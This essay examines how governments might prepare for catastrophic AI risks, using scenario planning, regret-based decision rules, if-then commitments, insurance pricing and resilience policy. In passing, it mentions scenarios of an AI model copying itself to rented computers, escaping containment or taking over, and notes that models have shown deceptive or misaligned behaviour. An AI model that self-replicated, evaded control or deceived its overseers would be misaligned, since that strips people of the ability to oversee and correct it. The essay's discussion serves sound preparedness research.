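Planners can also rank a danger first and still prepare for the wrong form of it. Pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, so the country had pandemic plans when COVID-19 arrived, but they didn't allow for people spreading the disease without symptoms. Asking people to stay at home when they feel ill, for example, does little to stop a virus that spreads before they feel ill. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

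Mengesha and colleagues recommend capability-based planning, which defence and homeland security planners already use. Officials imagine many different disasters and work out what the government would need to be able to do in each. Suppose an AI model copies itself to rented computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and whether that agency could legally force the owner of the computers to switch them off.

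### From scenarios to capabilities

The method starts with four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. The team asks three either-or questions about each class. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The team then looks for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations of answers. If several scenarios fit, it prefers the more severe ones.

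Preparing for a range of outcomes involves choosing varied scenarios, however likely each one is. American planners once derived a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list was skewed towards terrorism. But no set of scenarios can cover every future. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI, describes a study of 14 uncertain features of the future, such as who leads AI development. The possible values of these features combine into more than 15 million scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues' design allows for 32 scenarios, and the full table they describe has 28.

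They then list 65 capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. For every pairing of a capability with a scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the team calls gates:

1. Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
2. Could a competent government improvise it in time?
3. Would the response fail without it?

The rater also scores effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. One example is a government's power to make a cloud company shut down its customers' machines. The government needs this power if AI agents are spreading through those machines, and it probably can't improvise it, because passing a law takes too long. Using the power may be very effective, but it also cuts off innocent customers.

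Finally, the government chooses a rule for turning ratings into priorities. The team tried five.

| Rule | A capability scores in a scenario if it... |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
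| Worst case | passes the load-bearing rule in an existential scenario |

In the pilot, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under every rule except "decisive only". Mobilizing institutions met that rule in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use, the highest share. Coordination seems to help in most crises but rarely ends one by itself.

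Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the rankings stay this stable, a government could act before deciding how much risk it will accept. But the stability comes partly from overlap between the rules, which tends to make their rankings similar. Any capability that passes "decisive only" or "do no harm" in a scenario also passes "no-regret", and the worst-case rule is the load-bearing rule applied to fewer scenarios.

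The pilot also found that governments would have to prepare nearly all of these capabilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control but only 36% for cyberattacks, perhaps because governments already have agencies that deal with hackers.

These results are illustrations more than findings. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and did the rating itself. A full table would have 1,820 pairings, each needing several experts to rate it. The method also doesn't avoid probabilities entirely. If every scenario counts equally, adding scenarios about terrorism has the same effect as declaring terrorism more likely, as the American planners' list shows.

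### Choosing between plans

A government can't afford every useful capability, so it has to choose between plans. In the invented example below, one plan addresses only present harms such as fraud, another addresses only the extreme case, and a third, broader plan funds some measures for each, plus backups and emergency powers. The figures are losses in billions of dollars, including the cost of the plan.

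| Plan | Mild future | Severe future | Extreme future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms | 5 | 60 | 100 |
| Extreme only | 25 | 45 | 60 |
| Broad | 10 | 25 | 75 |

If the three futures have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the present-harms plan has the lowest expected loss, 10.9 against 12.0 for the broad plan. If the probabilities are 80%, 17% and 3%, the broad plan has the lowest expected loss, 14.5 against 17.2 for the present-harms plan. Nobody has evidence about AI that could distinguish between those two sets of probabilities, so we can't use expected loss to decide which plan is better.

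Minimax regret is a rule that needs no probabilities. A plan's regret is how much more we lose with it than we would have lost with the best plan for the future that occurs. In the severe future, for example, we lose 60 with the present-harms plan and 25 with the broad plan, so the regret of the present-harms plan is 35.

| Plan | Regret, mild | Regret, severe | Regret, extreme | Largest regret |
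|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms | 0 | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| Extreme only | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Broad | 5 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is the broad plan. This plan is a robust strategy, meaning that it performs acceptably across many possible futures, even though other plans do better in the mild and extreme ones.

But suppose the extreme future is a hundred times worse, with losses of 10,000, 6,000 and 7,500. The broad plan's largest regret is now 1,500, while the extreme-only plan's is still 20, so minimax regret now favors the extreme-only plan. The choice changes once the extreme losses are more than a third higher than in the first table. A planner who counts future generations will put the loss from extinction far more than a third higher than one who counts only people alive today. The two planners can therefore agree on which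 futures are possible, apply the same rule and choose different plans.

Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so a planner using it would still choose the extreme-only plan if the extreme future had a one-in-a-trillion chance. Considering the whole range of outcomes therefore doesn't by itself lead to a broad plan. A planner minimizing expected loss wouldn't choose the extreme-only plan at those odds. With the larger losses and probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, the broad plan has an expected loss of about 19, compared with about 33 for the extreme-only plan. A planner doesn't need precise probabilities, but does need a rough idea of whether the extreme future is a 1% risk or a negligible one.

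*Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (Farber, 2022) surveys other rules for regulators who can't estimate probabilities. US guidance from 2003 told agencies in this position to describe several scenarios, but gave little help in building or using them. One option is maximin, which means choosing the plan with the least bad worst case. In the first table, that is the extreme-only plan, which never loses more than 60. Farber calls maximin a blunt tool, particularly when precautions are very expensive.

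Farber sees more promise in a rule called α-maxmin, which takes a weighted average of each plan's best and worst results. The weight on the worst result, α, measures how pessimistic the decision-maker is. In the first table, the rule picks the present-harms plan if α is below 1/6, the broad plan if it is between 1/6 and 1/2, and the extreme-only plan if it is above 1/2. He likes that elected officials would have to state their pessimism openly, where voters and journalists could question it.

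But α-maxmin uses only the best and worst results, so it leaves out the severe future, a serious flaw for anyone concerned about the middle of the range. The rule would give the same answer if the broad plan lost 70 in that future instead of 25. Farber mentions a version that includes the middle outcomes, but it requires better knowledge of how likely they are.

Another approach is to improve the plans before choosing one. In robust decision making, which RAND researchers developed, a computer tests each plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. Analysts look for the conditions in which a plan fails, change the plan, and test it again. If hospital backups fail whenever one cloud company does, the analysts might add a backup that doesn't use that company. The method requires a model of how well each plan would work in each future, and nobody has such a model for AI. Mengesha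 and colleagues use people's ratings instead, so their results are much less reliable than a tested model's would be.

### What should trigger action?

Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend treating forecasts of AI progress as scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and governments could prepare for the early arrival of human-level AI in the same way. Some preparations, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test AI systems, are useful whenever it arrives. Others make sense only on a particular timeline. Strict near-term safety rules make sense if dangerous systems will arrive soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if change will be slow. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state which timeline they are assuming and to say in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. Their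 suggested triggers include AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, without human help, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

The evidence to watch depends on the policy. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it, so security measures should be based on what a model can do in tests. Governments can help workers in response to actual changes in wages and employment, but only if they have already built the benefit systems, which can take years.

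Sarma and colleagues are wary of triggers that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed many thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to choose a threshold in advance, and they argue about what it means once AI has passed it. Sarma and colleagues therefore think a trigger should start a reassessment. The weakness is that officials can reassess and then do nothing.

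If-then commitments are meant to prevent that by fixing the response in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must either have certain protections in place or delay the model.

In his main example, the dangerous ability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps above 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A developer whose model could do this would have to make sure that even determined users couldn't get such advice from it and that terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. People who expect this ability soon can support the commitment because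 it will soon require strong protections, and people who think the ability will never arrive can support it because it will require little more than testing models for the ability.

The tests are hard to run because researchers can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon. They use easier tasks instead, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably far from the threshold, but passing doesn't show that a model has reached it. Karnofsky therefore suggests acting when a model comes close to the threshold. He also warns that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, and that voluntary promises won't hold once a lot of money is at stake.

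Events have supported the warning about voluntary promises. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic released a third version of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). According to Mengesha and colleagues, any slowdown now depends on rivals taking measures that others can verify. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments. GovAI thought being honest was better than keeping promises the company wouldn't follow, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

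Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim of such policies was to make companies work urgently on protections. He writes that this didn't require ironclad promises, as long as falling short would be embarrassing. But a company that can rewrite its standard has less reason to be embarrassed, which strengthens the case for putting the most important thresholds into law.

A law also needs a government that can respond. New York will soon require companies to report critical safety incidents, but a report does little good if nobody who receives it can contain the system. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would state what they would do in particular scenarios, what would trigger those actions and what resources they would use. Officials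 could then notice, for example, that a hospital and its cloud provider each expected the other to restore the patient records. Some participants might have to deposit money that they would lose if they failed to act. Badly chosen triggers would still be a problem, because people stop listening after false alarms, and the harm grows if an alarm is missed.

### Pricing imagined disasters

Carpenter and colleagues propose having underwriters price imaginary AI disasters, which could give planners the rough probabilities they lack. After each disaster story, an agency would update its overall estimate of the risk using the underwriters' figures, which also reflect real events, and publish the result.

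Underwriters estimate the probabilities instead of the people who write the stories, because someone who has just invented a catastrophe may find it too convincing. Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that this separation can reduce exaggerated estimates. Their result depends on the assumption that underwriters make smaller errors about probability as the stories become more extreme, which nobody has tested for AI.

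The precedent from terrorism insurance is also weaker than it looks. Insurers asked about the imaginary bomb in Atlanta mainly had to estimate their losses, and they know what the buildings there are worth. Planners most need to know how often AI will help someone carry out an attack, and insurers have no comparable records for judging that. The mathematical model also assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. If the underwriters all make the same mistake, pricing more scenarios won't correct it, and there may be no real disaster to check the figures against.

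The stories could still be useful even if the figures are poor. Each one is a chain of events, so planners can look for places to break it. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Monitoring access to laboratories or requests to the model might prevent the attack.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable for policy, so they look for measures that would help however AI develops. They call this resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they divide these measures into four groups, three of which should help in any future: protecting institutions such as the free press, building technical expertise and openness about AI, and creating defences such as early warning systems and whistleblower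 protection. They call these "no regret" policies, although even a good warning system costs money that a government could spend on something else.

The fourth group includes encouraging competition and letting developers publish their models for anyone to use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to help if AI remains a normal technology, because it prevents a few companies from gaining too much power. But they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. Restricting powerful AI to a few developers has the opposite problem, so they doubt that a compromise between the two camps will work. They would cautiously encourage openness for now and be ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult, since nobody can recall a published model once people have copied it.

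*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that restrictions can delay the spread of AI by a few months at most. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and freely available models are only months behind the best ones. The essay therefore argues that governments should concentrate on defences that work whether or not an attacker uses AI. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, and governments could pay people to find security flaws in the software of schools and hospitals.

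A few months could still be valuable if hospitals use them to fix their software. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that giving defenders more time can help, so some restrictions and resilience can work together. They also admit that governments are bad at building resilience, because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company with a single order.

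Resilience is most useful for moderately severe outcomes. A hospital with its own generators can keep patients alive during a cyberattack that cuts power, but the generators wouldn't stop a superintelligence from taking over the country.

### Cost and diluted effort

A broad plan costs more than one that deals only with present harms. Sarma and colleagues point out that badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones and prevent research whose benefits nobody can ever measure. They also warn that planners can justify almost any spending if they only have to mention a possible catastrophe.

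In the first loss table, the broad plan costs an extra $5 billion if the future is mild. That is worth paying at probabilities of 80%, 17% and 3%, but not at 90%, 9% and 1%, so a critic who objects to the cost may be right. The objection is much weaker against cheap measures. Mengesha and colleagues propose first choosing a lead agency for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts it has at AI companies and in allied governments. In the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID pandemic, officials built such networks of contacts only after the crisis had begun.

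People who focus on extinction may worry instead that a broad plan spreads money too thinly. The pilot offers some support for this worry. In at least one loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 capabilities were essential and had no substitute, so a government that had built 11 of them might do no better than one that had built none. A government with a small budget may therefore do better to complete a few sets of capabilities than to start on every set.

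But preparations for different disasters overlap. Nine of the 13 capabilities were useful in scenarios that were globally catastrophic but not existential. The existential scenarios added only four, all for containing an AI system by cutting off its computers, the model, its users' access or the infrastructure it depends on. If the full list of 65 shows the same pattern, preparing for existential scenarios would mean adding a fairly short list of capabilities to a plan for smaller catastrophes.

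### What if only a halt would help?

Some people think none of this would be enough. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, describes a commitment someone might have written in 2020 to pause AI development if models showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have now shown such behaviour or come close to it, and nobody knows how to prevent it reliably, so the post concludes that companies should pause.

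Nobody made that commitment, and it is easy to choose a threshold after AI has crossed it. But the post identifies a real danger that people will get used to each new ability and keep moving the threshold. Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments probably can't be cautious enough for people who believe the risks are huge and imminent.

We can add a halt to the first loss table. Suppose its loss is 70 in the mild and severe futures, because people give up the benefits of AI, but only 5 in the extreme one. If the mild and severe futures are equally likely, the halt has the lowest expected loss once the probability of the extreme future passes about 43%. If all the extreme losses are a hundred times larger, the threshold falls to about 0.7%. So a person can favour a halt while thinking extinction very unlikely, and showing only that extinction is improbable doesn't answer their argument.

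What minimax regret recommends also depends on which options planners are willing to list. Adding the halt reduces the lowest loss in the extreme future to 5, which raises the broad plan's largest regret from 15 to 70 and the extreme-only plan's to 55. The halt's largest regret is 65. The rule now picks the extreme-only plan, although none of the original losses has changed.

These figures assume that the halt works. Suppose that in the extreme future it has a 50% chance of failing because some country secretly continues, and that failure would mean a loss of 100. The expected loss in that future then rises from 5 to 52.5, only slightly better than the extreme-only plan's 60. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controls on AI would be very hard to enforce, and anyone who agrees has reason to prepare for the halt to fail.

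To enforce a halt, governments would have to find the computers used to train advanced AI, check what they are doing and be able to shut them down. Governments would need much the same abilities to contain an AI system that had escaped, so they could start building these abilities before anyone agreed to a halt.
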